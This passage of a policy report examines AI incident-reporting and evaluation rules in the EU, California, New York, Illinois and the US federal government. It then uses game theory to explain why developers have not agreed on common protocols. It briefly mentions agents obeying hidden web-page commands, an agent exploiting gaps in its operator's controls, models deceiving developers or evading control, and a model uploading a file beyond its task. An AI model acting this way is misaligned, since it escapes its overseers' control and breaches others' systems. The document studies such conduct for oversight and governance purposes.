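The word "uninstructed" considerably narrows the first definition. If an attacker hides commands in a web page and the agent obeys them, the agencies treat the agent as instructed, so the primary cause is the hidden commands rather than the agent's own conduct. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) stresses that a control incident counts even if it affects no one outside the company. The federal definition also doesn't require deception, whereas the comparable Californian trigger does. An agent that openly exploited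 a gap in its operator's controls could therefore fit the federal definition but not California's.

The agencies' reporting requests start with the people affected. According to the National Law Review, they advise developers to:

- notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, including third parties that were not its final target
- give the responders at those organizations timelines and transcripts
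- make every report that the law requires, then voluntarily share incidents and near misses with AI centres at NIST and the NSA
- explain the agent's unsanctioned actions in those voluntary reports, and not only the damage to a system
- inform the public when and where they have to.

The National Law Review expects these definitions to shape contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits, so they may gain force indirectly. They do not yet come with a common reporting form. In November, NIST published findings from a May workshop attended by more than 400 people. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, the participants' recommendations included common report formats and consistent terms for classifying incidents.

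### Duties to evaluate models

Governments prescribe less about evaluations. The table below sets out the main requirements.

| Rule | What developers or officials test | Who tests | Access | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | CBRN, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control | The developer and, for most new frontier models, independent outsiders | Adequate for the risk; at least 20 business days recommended | The safety framework, which may be a summary or redacted |
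| California SB 53 | CBRN, autonomous cyber-attacks, serious crimes by AI, evasion of control | The developer; outsiders optional | No minimum | The framework and, for each new model, summaries of risk assessments, their results and any outside involvement |
| New York RAISE Act | Similar catastrophic risks | The developer; outsiders optional | No minimum | A more detailed framework than California's |
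| Illinois SB 315 | Similar catastrophic risks | The developer, with an independent auditor every year from 2028 | Rules on auditors' access | The framework from 2028, reports on new models and information on audit results |
| Federal order of June 2026 | Advanced cyber capabilities | Federal agencies | Voluntary, up to 30 days before release | Classified process |

The AI Act comes closest to requiring a common method. Article 55 requires evaluations that follow standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art, but it doesn't specify a protocol. The Code mostly sets conditions for good testing. Evaluators should have enough computing power, staff and documentation. Where security allows, they should be able to examine the model's internal signals and its written reasoning, and to test a version with minimal safeguards.

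The Code also requires independent external evaluators, unless a new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. It recommends giving them at least 20 business days, or about four weeks. The 30 days in the federal order are instead an upper limit on voluntary access for the government. A European evaluator with four weeks and a model without safeguards could do much more thorough work than one with three days and the public version.

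California instead requires large developers to publish a framework that includes their own capability thresholds, as Center for AI Safety's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* explains. They must also describe how they approach national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices, according to the bill summary on CalMatters. This is a lighter duty than following them. But once a company has published its framework, the law requires the company to follow it, and each breach can cost up to $1 million.

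Suppose that, of the two invented developers, Alder promises in its framework to run one attempt at each cyber-attack task and Birch promises ten. If both run only one, California can fine Birch for breaking its promise but not Alder, although they ran the same test. The law makes both companies' statements more reliable, which helps anyone who has to trust them, but it doesn't make their results comparable, and it puts the company that promises more at greater legal risk.

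A developer can reduce that risk by promising less, either by writing its framework in general terms or by revising it and publishing the change within 30 days. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) treat the level of detail in frameworks as one of the early choices that will shape California's approach for years. New York's demand for more detail discourages general terms, but describing a weak test in detail doesn't make the test stronger.

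California's public summaries give readers some useful information. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that developers can place the required information in the system cards they already publish. Every three months, large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a nonpublic summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, so officials may learn of a dangerous model before its release.

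### Outside checks

Lawmakers have tried several times to require independent testing of models. CSIS recounts that New York's bill originally required outside evaluators, but the requirement was removed after fierce opposition. California added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 but dropped it from the final text. Developers in both states must now disclose whether they used outside evaluators, but they don't have to use them.

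Illinois went further than earlier laws, which ask developers to assess and disclose their own risks. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes independent verification as the main addition. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent third party every year. Latham & Watkins calls this a "compliance audit", which is more exact than CSIS's classification of it as a compulsory outside evaluation, because the auditor checks whether a company has met its obligations, including implementing the framework it wrote. An auditor could therefore pass both Alder and Birch after confirming that Alder ran one attempt per task and Birch ran ten, as each had promised.

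The law also covers auditors' access and reports, how long companies keep records, and what they publish about the results, according to LegiScan's summary of *IL SB0315*. These provisions could still make audits more consistent with each other than developers' own accounts are.

California has begun to regulate the organizations and auditors that assess AI systems. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organizations that can assess AI systems for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Governor Gavin Newsom signed both bills and then, in September, ordered state agencies to implement them faster, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

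Independence matters because auditors may depend on the companies they examine. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI laboratories, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). Rules on who may audit can reduce that pressure, but two equally independent auditors may still use different tests. In November, Newsom's expert panel proposed, among other measures, requiring every developer to undergo independent testing against state standards and setting a 48-hour deadline for incident reports. Neither proposal is law.

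The federal government is preparing its own test. The June order instructed the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to develop a classified process for measuring AI models' cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026). The results will determine which systems count as "covered frontier models", according to a summary of the order, the House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security EO One Pager* (2026). If the agencies apply one procedure to every model, they will have a common method and threshold for cyber-attacks. But developers decide whether to offer early access, and the public cannot use the process to compare their scores because it is classified.

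### Process, publication or prescription?

The next table shows how strongly governments act on each layer of a protocol, from guidance to a prescribed method.

| Layer | Incident reports | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | The EU and the states prescribe definitions, which differ; the October practices offer federal ones as guidance | The EU and the states prescribe lists of risks |
| Trigger | The EU and the states prescribe deadlines; the federal demand for immediate reports has no clear legal force | The states require a report on each new model; the EU requires outside testing for most new frontier models |
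| Method | The EU requires a root-cause analysis but leaves the technique open | The EU sets general standards for testing; the states require developers to publish their own approach |
| Format | The EU and California prescribe the main topics of a report | California prescribes topics for public summaries |
| Threshold | Severity shortens some deadlines; in California, a state power to order an emergency shutdown is only a proposal | California binds developers to thresholds they set themselves; the federal cyber threshold is classified |

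For evaluations, governments largely prescribe only processes or hold companies to whatever method they publish. California, New York and Illinois build on the developer's own framework, and auditors in Illinois check compliance with the law, not performance on a common test. The EU goes further by specifying which risks to evaluate and the working conditions of evaluators, which brings its Code close to requiring companies to meet a named standard. But signatories can still choose their tasks, number of attempts and scoring rule.

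That description understates the requirements for incident reports. California sets the same reporting rules for every frontier developer it covers, so a developer cannot decide that 30 days is a reasonable deadline or that a model's deception of its developers is not worth reporting. The main things the state has not prescribed are how to investigate an incident and how to count it.

The three states have similar rules for publishing a framework and reporting incidents, but no common standard for the tests. Davis Wright Tremaine's lawyers argue that the states have in effect created a national compliance standard. They have a point about publishing and reporting, although California allows five times as long for most reports as the other two states. But ten developers can all satisfy the same law by publishing frameworks with test scores on ten different scales.

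Lawmakers had a reason to leave the method open. Singer and colleagues warn that acting too early could entrench ineffective policies, while acting too late could expose people to serious harm. SB 53 relies on the companies' expertise and uses their disclosures to gather evidence for later rules. This is a sensible way to learn which tests work, but the evidence is comparable only if developers describe their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them.

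The EU could move to a common method without amending the AI Act. Under Article 55, developers can demonstrate compliance by following a European harmonised standard, a technical document that European standards bodies draw up at the Commission's request. Such a standard could specify the tasks, the number of attempts and how to treat cheating. Developers could still use another method, but they would have to persuade the Commission that it was adequate.

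## Why have developers not settled on common protocols by themselves?

Developers can agree on a common protocol without a law, and they have already converged on the outline of a safety framework, where agreement took little effort and no company lost by it. In other cases, a company may want its rivals to adopt its own practice, fear being the only one to adopt a burdensome practice, or gain by staying silent while others report. Game theorists, who study choices whose outcomes depend on what other people choose, treat these as different problems, and companies can solve only some of them by talking to one another.

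### Conventions and focal points

The economist Thomas Schelling asked a group of students when and where they would meet a stranger in New York City if the two could not communicate beforehand. Any time and place would work if both people chose it. The most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling explained that people expect one another to choose an option that stands out, which became known as a focal point. A focal point need not be the best option, and what stands out to one group may not stand out to another.

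The philosopher David Lewis drew on Schelling's work in *Convention* (1969) to explain how a practice can last without a formal agreement or an authority behind it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out his definition. A regular practice in a recurring situation is a convention if:

1. everyone follows it
2. everyone expects the others to follow it
3. everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions
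4. everyone wants the whole group to follow it, as long as all or all but one already do
5. everyone would feel the same way about some incompatible alternative, if the group followed that instead.

These facts must also be common knowledge, meaning everyone knows them, knows that everyone else knows them, and so on. Americans drive on the right by convention. A single driver who moved to the left would cause a crash, but the left would work equally well if everyone used it.

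In an equilibrium, no party gains by changing its own choice alone. Lewis's fourth condition adds that, in a convention, each party also wants the others to keep to their choices. A company that hides its failures may have no reason to stop, yet still want its rivals to disclose theirs. Secrecy could then be an equilibrium without being a convention in Lewis's sense.

In the games below, Alder and Birch, the two invented developers, each choose once and at the same time. The payoffs are illustrative. A higher number is better for the firm, and Alder's payoff comes first in each cell.

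### When any common rule will do

Suppose two firms have to decide how to count incidents. They can file one report for each fault or one for each affected customer. Neither firm cares which rule they use, but both benefit from using the same one, because their counts can then be combined into industry statistics.

| Illustrative payoffs | Birch: one report per fault | Birch: one report per customer |
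|---|---|---|
| **Alder: one report per fault** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Alder: one report per customer** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

This is a pure coordination game with two equilibria, one for each rule. If both firms guessed at random, they would match half the time and expect a payoff of 1 each. A phone call would raise that to 2, because once Alder proposed a rule, Birch would have no reason to refuse it and neither firm would have a reason to break it. A published form that stated a counting rule could also coordinate the firms by serving as a focal point, provided each firm knew that the other had seen it.

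A pure coordination problem is easy to solve, so it is a poor explanation for lasting differences between developers' protocols. Leading developers already talk to one another through the Frontier Model Forum, and they could have chosen common protocols if agreeing on a choice were the only obstacle. The spread of safety frameworks fits this reasoning, since companies had little reason to prefer a different outline from the one METR proposed.

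### When each firm prefers its own rule

Alder runs one attempt at each cyber-attack task and Birch runs ten. Each firm has software, trained staff and years of results that depend on its own method. Both would rather share a method than publish scores that nobody can compare, but each wants the other to switch.

| Illustrative payoffs | Birch: one attempt | Birch: ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder: one attempt** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
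| **Alder: ten attempts** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Game theorists call this the battle of the sexes, after a couple who want to spend the evening together but prefer different events. Both matching outcomes are equilibria. In a third, mixed equilibrium, each firm chooses at random with fixed probabilities.

Let *p* be the probability that Alder chooses one attempt. Birch expects 2*p* from choosing one attempt and 3(1 − *p*) from choosing ten. Birch will leave its choice to chance only if these amounts are equal, so *p* is 3/5. The same reasoning for Alder gives Birch a 2/5 probability of choosing one attempt. The firms therefore choose the same method with probability (3/5 × 2/5) + (2/5 × 3/5) = 12/25, or 48%. Each firm expects 3 × 2/5 = 1.2, which is less than the 2 it would get if both used the method the other firm prefers.

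The mixed equilibrium is a reasonable picture of two firms that cannot predict whether the other will hold out or give way, even though companies don't pick test methods at random. The firms would do better to follow a signal that both can see. If they agreed to use one attempt when a coin landed heads and ten when it landed tails, they would always match and expect 2.5 each. Neither would gain by ignoring the coin while the other followed it. The Encyclopedia compares this arrangement, known as a correlated equilibrium, to drivers following a traffic light.

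Farrell and Simcoe (2009) model standards committees as a war of attrition, in which each side holds out and hopes the other will give way. Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, each want their own protocol adopted. The winner gets 3 and the other gets 2, but each month of disagreement reduces both payoffs by 0.1. If Alder wins after ten months, it ends up with 3 − 1 = 2, the same as if it had conceded on the first day. Birch ends up with 2 − 1 = 1.

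In Farrell and Simcoe's model, the delay helps select better proposals. But choosing at random straight away can produce a better result, and a neutral party who breaks deadlocks can improve on both, even without knowing which proposal is better. Makers of 56K modems had a similar problem in the 1990s, when two incompatible standards of about equal quality held back adoption. The International Telecommunication Union then issued a third, and the industry converged on it.

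The table assumes, perhaps wrongly, that both firms want to use the same protocol. If Birch expects a common test to show that its model is weaker, it may prefer scores that nobody can compare. A developer that can advertise whichever harness gives the higher number, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra, would also lose that option under a single rule. No rule satisfies both firms if one wants comparison and the other wants to avoid it.

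### When a firm fears being the only careful one

Thorough testing takes staff, computing power and time before a launch. Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, both benefit if they both test thoroughly, perhaps because customers then trust the whole industry. If only one does so, it launches late and loses its market. Testing less gives either firm a predictable, middling result whatever its rival does.

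| Illustrative payoffs | Birch: thorough | Birch: thin |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder: thorough** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Alder: thin** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt after Rousseau's example of hunters who need one another to catch a stag but can each catch a hare alone. If both firms test thoroughly, neither gains by changing alone, and the same is true if both test thinly.

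If Alder believes that Birch will test thoroughly with probability *p*, it expects 4*p* from testing thoroughly and 3 from testing thinly, so it should test thoroughly only if *p* is at least 3/4. At 70% confidence, thorough testing is worth 2.8, so Alder will test thinly. If Birch has the same doubt, both firms get 3 instead of 4, even though neither is reckless and each prefers that both test thoroughly.

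Thin testing here would not meet Lewis's definition of a convention, because a firm that tests thinly gets 3 whatever the other firm does, so it has no reason to want the other to do the same. The Encyclopedia credits the philosopher Seumas Miller with this point about hunting hares. Each firm keeps testing thinly because it doubts the other will test thoroughly, not because it benefits from matching.

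What would make the doubt easier to overcome? Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, list five factors that help AI companies cooperate on safety when competition pushes them to cut corners. Each factor corresponds to a part of the assurance game. Write *a* for the payoff when both firms are thorough, *b* for a lone thorough firm, *c* for its thin rival and *d* for both thin. As long as *a* is greater than *c* and *d* is greater than *b*, a firm will test thoroughly only if

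*p* ≥ (*d* − *b*) / [(*a* − *c*) + (*d* − *b*)].

With the payoffs above, this is 3/(1 + 3), or 3/4. The next table changes one payoff at a time.

| Factor in Askell and colleagues' list | Part of the game | Illustrative change | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | *p* | A firm becomes more confident in its rival | Still 3/4, but easier to reach |
| Shared gains from cooperation | *a* | 4 rises to 6 | 1/2 |
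| Small losses for a firm that cooperates alone | *b* | 0 rises to 2 | 1/2 |
| Small gains from not reciprocating | *c* | 3 falls to 1 | 1/2 |
| Shared losses if nobody cooperates | *d* | 3 falls to 1 | 1/2 |

Askell and colleagues describe their analysis as a study of pessimistic scenarios, not a prediction. They assume that being first to market brings at least a moderate advantage, but acknowledge that this may not hold for AI, since a later entrant can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. Without that advantage, a careful firm loses less by launching late, so *b* is higher and the firm needs less assurance about its rival.

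Companies can also build trust directly. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes how OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own internal evaluations on the other's public models in 2025. An exchange like this gives each company some evidence of how seriously the other takes testing. But because each used its own tests, they could cooperate without agreeing on a common method.

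### When silence pays

If each firm has had an incident that no outsider has noticed, a firm that discloses its own helps its rival avoid the same fault, but gets bad headlines and loses customers.

| Illustrative payoffs | Birch: discloses | Birch: stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder: discloses** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Alder: stays silent** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Birch discloses, Alder gets 4 by staying silent and 3 by disclosing. If Birch stays silent, Alder gets 2 by staying silent and 1 by disclosing. Silence is better by one point in both cases, and Birch faces the same choice. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which the firms end up with 2 each although each would get 3 if both disclosed.

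A firm does better by staying silent even if it is certain its rival will disclose, so the firms do not face a coordination problem. A standard form, a focal point or a phone call between them would not change that incentive. Mutual silence also fails Lewis's fourth condition for a convention, because each firm would gain if the other disclosed.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) contains a version of this argument. It proposes norms for disclosing research and having adversaries check it, and notes that a laboratory adopting them alone would bear the burdens without reciprocal benefits. That claim fits a prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game equally well, because a firm that adopts the norms alone does badly in both. Only in a prisoner's dilemma would a firm still prefer silence once its rivals were disclosing.

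Developers also deal with each other repeatedly, which makes candour more likely. The economist Robert Sugden argues that people or firms in repeated prisoner's dilemmas may settle into "tit-for-tat", where each cooperates as long as the other does. The Encyclopedia presents tit-for-tat as a challenge to Lewis's account of convention, because it looks like a convention but doesn't solve a coordination problem.

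Whether Alder does better by disclosing its incidents depends on how patient it is. Suppose Birch discloses its own incidents until it discovers that Alder is hiding some, and then never discloses again. Let δ be the weight that Alder gives to a payoff one round later, compared with the same payoff now. If Birch finds out after one round, Alder gains one point immediately and loses one point in every later round, so disclosing is at least as good for Alder if δ is 1/2 or more. If discovery takes *k* rounds, the condition becomes δ^*k* ≥ 1/2.

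With monthly rounds and an eleven-month delay before others discover that a developer has hidden an incident, the discount factor δ has to be at least 0.94 for disclosure to be the better choice. The public appears to have taken roughly eleven months to learn that an OpenAI model had uploaded a file so that it could cite it. If nobody ever discovers a hidden incident, even a very patient developer does better by staying silent, so reciprocity works worst for the incidents that are easiest to hide.

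Punishment may also hurt the firm that carries it out. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) models firms in an AI race that can promise each other to act safely. The promise binds only if all parties accept it, and a firm that refuses can take risks without penalty. A firm can punish a rival that breaks its promise, but doing so slows both firms, so a firm close to a launch might not punish a broken promise.

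A prisoner's dilemma is a good model of disclosure only if firms can usually keep incidents secret by staying silent. Hugging Face detected the July breach before OpenAI traced it to its own models, so silence would not have kept that breach secret. Suppose the risk of exposure reduces a lone silent firm's payoff from 4 to 2.5. Disclosure then has the higher payoff when the other firm also discloses, and the game becomes an assurance game. In this game, a firm has reason to disclose only if it is at least two-thirds confident that its rival will too. Anthropic's decision to report its breaches after OpenAI had reported its own would fit that game, although Anthropic may just have expected the news to come out.

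### Which layer resembles which game?

The table below assigns the five layers of a protocol to the games. The trigger layer appears twice, because deciding when to test and deciding when to report an incident raise different problems.

| Layer | Closest game | Reason | When another game fits better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Pure coordination | The order and names of fields favour nobody | A field that exposes something damaging brings back the prisoner's dilemma |
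| Vocabulary | Conflicting preferences | Everyone benefits from common terms, but each firm prefers definitions that leave out its own usual failures | If no duty depends on a term, any definition will do |
| Method | Conflicting preferences | Each firm wants the others to adopt its tests and scoring | If the common method is costly, firms need assurance; a firm that expects to rank last may want no common method |
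| Trigger for tests | Assurance | Early and frequent testing delays a launch, which hurts less if rivals wait too | If a firm gains most by launching while its rivals test, it is a prisoner's dilemma |
| Trigger for incident reports | Prisoner's dilemma | An early report exposes one firm's failure while rivals stay silent | If outsiders would find out anyway, it is closer to assurance |
| Threshold | Assurance | A firm that halts alone loses ground, but may accept a halt that binds everyone | If overtaking a halted rival is worth more than a joint halt, it is a prisoner's dilemma |

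Format is the easiest part of a protocol to agree on, and agreement on it can hide a failure to agree on the rest. Two companies could adopt the OECD's incident form but leave the optional field for the system's name blank whenever naming it would embarrass them. They would share a format, but each would still have an incentive to withhold damaging information, even though both would be better off if both disclosed it.

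The evidence on thresholds is harder to interpret, because developers' statements don't show whether they are in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic no longer promises to pause even if its rivals don't, and OpenAI wants leading developers to agree on common standards. Both positions are consistent with an assurance game, in which a firm will accept limits if its rivals do. But a firm in a prisoner's dilemma has reason to say the same thing, because it benefits if its rivals believe it and slow down.

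In *GT-HarmBench*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) give a similar classification, matching the adoption of safe practices to the stag hunt, standard-setting to pure coordination or the battle of the sexes, and races for capability to the prisoner's dilemma. They also show that such matches are loose. They asked a language model, GPT-5.1, which of six simple games could describe each of the 1,612 risks in a public database. Of these risks, 604 involved several parties whose choices affected one another, and each of those 604 fitted about three games on average.

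Two people then read 30 scenarios that GPT-5.1 had written from these matches, and agreed on the game in 26 of them. This is good evidence that the scenarios are clear. But GPT-5.1 wrote each one to fit a chosen game, so the agreement doesn't show that the underlying risk has that game's structure.

Other evidence suggests that the main obstacle is weak incentives rather than coordination alone. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability. If developers already have usable methods and don't apply them, the likelier explanations are cost, fear of falling behind competitors and the advantages of not disclosing problems.

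### Old practices and slow committees

Firms can stay with an old standard even when all of them would gain by switching. The economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner showed in 1985 that this depends on what firms know about one another. If every firm prefers the new standard and knows that the others do too, one can switch first and count on the rest to follow. If firms are unsure of one another's preferences, each may wait for another to switch first, so that none switches.

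In an assurance game, a firm may wait to adopt a new protocol even when both firms would be better off using it. In this example, the old protocol is worth 3 to each of two firms, Alder and Birch. The new one is worth 4 to each if both use it, but 0 to a firm that uses it alone. The firms can switch on either of two dates, so a firm that waits can still follow the other. Alder thinks there is a 20% chance that Birch will switch on the first date and a 50% chance that Birch will wait and then follow Alder. Switching first is worth 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 to Alder, while waiting is worth 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.2, so Alder does better by waiting.

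Alder therefore waits. To switch first, it would need to be 80% confident that Birch would end up on the new protocol, compared with 75% if it had only one chance to choose. If Birch reasons the same way, neither firm switches. Talking can solve this if both firms prefer the new protocol, but it may not help if one secretly prefers the old one.

The first firm to switch may also lose more than those that follow. Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, found that early adopters bear a disproportionate share of the burden while an industry moves gradually from one standard to another. An AI developer that adopted a new test method could not compare its results with those of its own earlier models, or with those of rivals until they switched too. It could run both methods for a while, but would have to pay for both.

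Inertia is sometimes reasonable. Farrell and Saloner also describe "excess momentum", where users rush to a new standard and strand those who still depend on the old one. A smaller developer with one well-tested set of evaluations could be stranded if the largest companies switched together.

Committees can help firms move at the same time. *Coordination through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) compared a committee, whose members negotiate before they commit, with market leadership, where one firm commits and hopes others will follow. The committee was slower but more likely to reach a common standard, and it did better overall even after accounting for the value of speed. A mixture of the two did better still, because a firm could break a deadlock by acting first.

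Safety frameworks spread through this kind of mixture, since one company piloted the idea before others made a joint promise at the Seoul summit. No comparable process has produced a common test method. The 1988 result applies to firms that want to match but disagree about how, so it is relevant to test methods and definitions. It gives no reason to expect a committee to persuade a firm to reveal an incident it would rather hide.

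### How much depends on the assumed payoffs?

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) criticizes writing on AI safety for lacking a formal analysis of why coordination fails. That is too sweeping, since the 2021 model of safety promises is one such analysis. But much of the formal work is about how fast companies develop AI, and choosing a common protocol raises somewhat different problems.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety work could catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), which followed that call, models two profit-seeking firms and a safety threshold that rises at a steady rate. Once the leading firm's capability passes the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk does not fall as the gap widens. The firm that is behind always races. The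 leader races until it is a chosen distance above the threshold, then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up.

Whether firms pace themselves in this way depends on how quickly the risk grows, how fast safety improves and how much the firms value future profits. If risk rises in proportion to the gap, racing remains an equilibrium even when safety improves almost as fast as capability can. To follow its strategy, the leader must also know that it is ahead and how far it is above the threshold. Real developers would need comparable evaluations to know either, so they may need a common test method before they can pace themselves voluntarily.

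The results of Alder and Birch's games also depend on assumptions, some more than others. In the disclosure game, silence is the better choice under any payoffs with the same ranking, however small the gain, but the 3/4 threshold in the assurance game depends on the exact payoffs. The Encyclopedia's stag hunt gives each player 2 for a joint stag, 1 for a hare and 0 for hunting the stag alone, which lowers the threshold to 1/2. Its battle of the sexes has payoffs of 2 and 1 where the table above has 3 and 2, and the players then match only 44% of the time.

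Choosing the right game matters more than any of these figures, and the choice often depends on whether a developer would rather disclose when its rivals do. A developer with that preference needs assurance that its rivals will disclose, but assurance won't help if it would still rather stay silent. None of these models measures real companies' preferences. Cobben and colleagues had GPT-5.1 write their payoffs on a scale from −10 to 10, and Askell and colleagues assumed the first-mover advantage on which their analysis depends.

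## What does a legal mandate change in a coordination game?

A law can change what a company does by changing its payoffs, usually by attaching a fine to one of its options, or by changing what it expects its rivals to do. Expectations matter in three of the four games between the two invented developers, Alder and Birch, because each firm's best choice depends on the other's. In the fourth game, where the firms decide whether to disclose a hidden incident, staying silent gives each firm a higher payoff whatever its rival does, so the law has to change the payoffs.

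### Three accounts of how law shapes expectations

Suppose a country's drivers have not settled on a side of the road, and the government announces that everyone should keep left. McAdams (2000) argues in *A Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law* that drivers may do so even if everyone knows the government will never punish anybody for keeping right. Each driver has heard the announcement, assumes the others have heard it too, and wants to avoid a collision. They can do this without respecting the government or thinking that left is better than right.

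A newspaper could create a focal point too, but McAdams, a law professor, thinks laws often do it better. Laws tend to get more publicity, and they stand out when many private voices recommend different things. Officials whose announcements people follow also gain a reputation for being followed, which makes people more likely to follow their next announcement.

McAdams uses an example from Schelling to extend the theory to cases where people prefer different rules, without which it would matter little. When a traffic light fails and a bystander starts directing cars, the driver who has to wait would rather go first. She waits anyway, because she expects the other car to move and a crash would be worse for both. Such signals work only within limits. Drivers will respect a white line somewhat off the centre of the road, but they will ignore one that leaves a lane too narrow for a car.

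In *The republic of beliefs* (2018), the economist Kaushik Basu applies the same idea to the people who enforce the law. To explain why written laws have any effect, he treats politicians, judges and bureaucrats as players with interests of their own. Herbert Gintis illustrates the argument with a speed limit in a comment reposted on a forum as *Do people know Kaushik Basu's theory of law as focal point?* A motorist slows down because a police officer might fine him. The officer writes the ticket because her captain would otherwise punish her, and the captain has a similar reason. Each of them acts on a belief about what someone else will do. If Basu is right, a fine affects Alder's choice only if Alder believes that officials will collect it.

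In *Republic of Beliefs*, Dasgupta and Radoniqi (2021) tested Basu's idea by changing what participants in an experiment believed about the legal environment. Their results suggest that an anti-corruption law alone is not enough to reduce corruption, especially in countries with weak enforcement.

Gillian Hadfield and Barry Weingast's *What Is Law?* (2012) models punishment by private parties. Buyers can punish a cheating seller by refusing to buy, but the seller suffers only if enough of them refuse at once. Each buyer has her own idea of what counts as cheating, so some may refuse while others keep buying. If a public body classifies conduct as acceptable or wrongful, the buyers can act together without a police force. Banks and hospitals could likewise drop an AI developer that hid an incident, but only if they agreed on what it should have reported. McAdams describes a similar arrangement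 in medieval Iceland, where courts could not enforce their judgments and the winner's relatives enforced them instead.

### What an announcement can settle by itself

Suppose a government publishes a rule without a penalty. Alder and Birch must each choose between filing one incident report per fault and one per customer, and each gets 2 if they match and 0 if they don't. Either firm will follow the published rule if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do so. If the announcement raises both firms' estimates slightly above 50%, they will both follow the rule and get 2 each, instead of the 1 they would expect from guessing.

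Test methods are harder to coordinate because Alder prefers one attempt per task and Birch prefers ten. A shared method is worth 3 to the firm that prefers it and 2 to the other. If the government names one attempt, and *q* is Birch's confidence that Alder will follow, Birch expects 2*q* from following and 3(1 − *q*) from keeping its own method. Birch will follow only if *q* is at least 3/5. Alder, which prefers the rule, needs only 2/5 confidence that Birch will follow. If both follow, Alder gets 3 and Birch gets 2, compared with 1.2 each when neither can predict the other, so even Birch gains from the rule.

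The more Birch gives up by following the rule, the more confident it must be that Alder will follow it too. If a shared ten-attempt test were worth 9 to Birch instead of 3, Birch would have to be 82% sure that Alder would use one attempt before it did the same. If Birch would rather publish scores that nobody can compare than use one attempt, no announcement will change its choice.

In the assurance game, thorough testing is worthwhile only if both firms do it. Even after an announcement, each firm must still see at least a 3/4 chance that the other will test thoroughly before doing so itself. The announcement can help only by making each firm more confident in the other, and a firm that wrongly trusts its rival gets 0 instead of 3. McAdams gives the example of pilots who must coordinate their flight paths. Even if the government announced a radio procedure, a crash would be so bad that pilots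 might not rely on everyone to use it, and might take burdensome precautions or stay on the ground. He concludes that such cases may need sanctions.

An announcement may help a little with disclosure if the firms interact repeatedly. McAdams and Nadler (2008), in *Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law*, give the example of people who overfish a bay. They would all gain from restraint, but that could mean limiting licences, catches or fishing days, and they cannot punish cheating until they agree on what counts as cheating. Alder and Birch would likewise have to agree on whether a firm should disclose a near miss. A published definition could settle that, though it would not expose incidents that a firm hides.

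### What a fine adds

An announcement can make a firm more confident that its rival will test thoroughly, while a fine reduces how confident the firm must be before it is better off testing thoroughly too. The next table shows the assurance game with an expected fine of 1 subtracted from every payoff for thin testing.

| Illustrative payoffs | Birch: thorough | Birch: thin |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder: thorough** | 4, 4 | 0, 2 |
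| **Alder: thin** | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |

If Alder thinks Birch will test thoroughly with probability *p*, it expects a payoff of 4*p* from thorough testing and 3 − *f* from thin testing, where *f* is the expected fine. It will test thoroughly if *p* is at least (3 − *f*)/4. An expected fine of 1 lowers this threshold from 3/4 to 1/2. An expected fine of 3 lowers it to 0, because thin testing then yields 0 and thorough testing never yields less.

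Much smaller fines can be enough for firms that almost trust each other. If Alder is 70% confident in Birch, any expected fine above 0.2 makes Alder test thoroughly. Alder also knows that Birch faces the same fine, which gives Alder reason to become more confident in Birch.

Staying silent yields one point more than disclosing, so the expected fine for silence must exceed 1 to make disclosure the better choice. The next table uses 1.5.

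| Illustrative payoffs | Birch: discloses | Birch: stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder: discloses** | 3, 3 | 1, 2.5 |
| **Alder: stays silent** | 2.5, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Both firms now do better by disclosing. But the expected fine is the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it. If the authorities detect one hidden incident in five, the fine must exceed 5, and if they detect one in 20, it must exceed 20. If they also pursue only half the cases they detect, as Basu's argument implies they might, those figures double to 10 and 40.

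Real penalties may be too low by this measure. With a 20% chance of detection, California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation amounts to an expected penalty of $200,000, and a developer might pay more than that to avoid a week of bad publicity.

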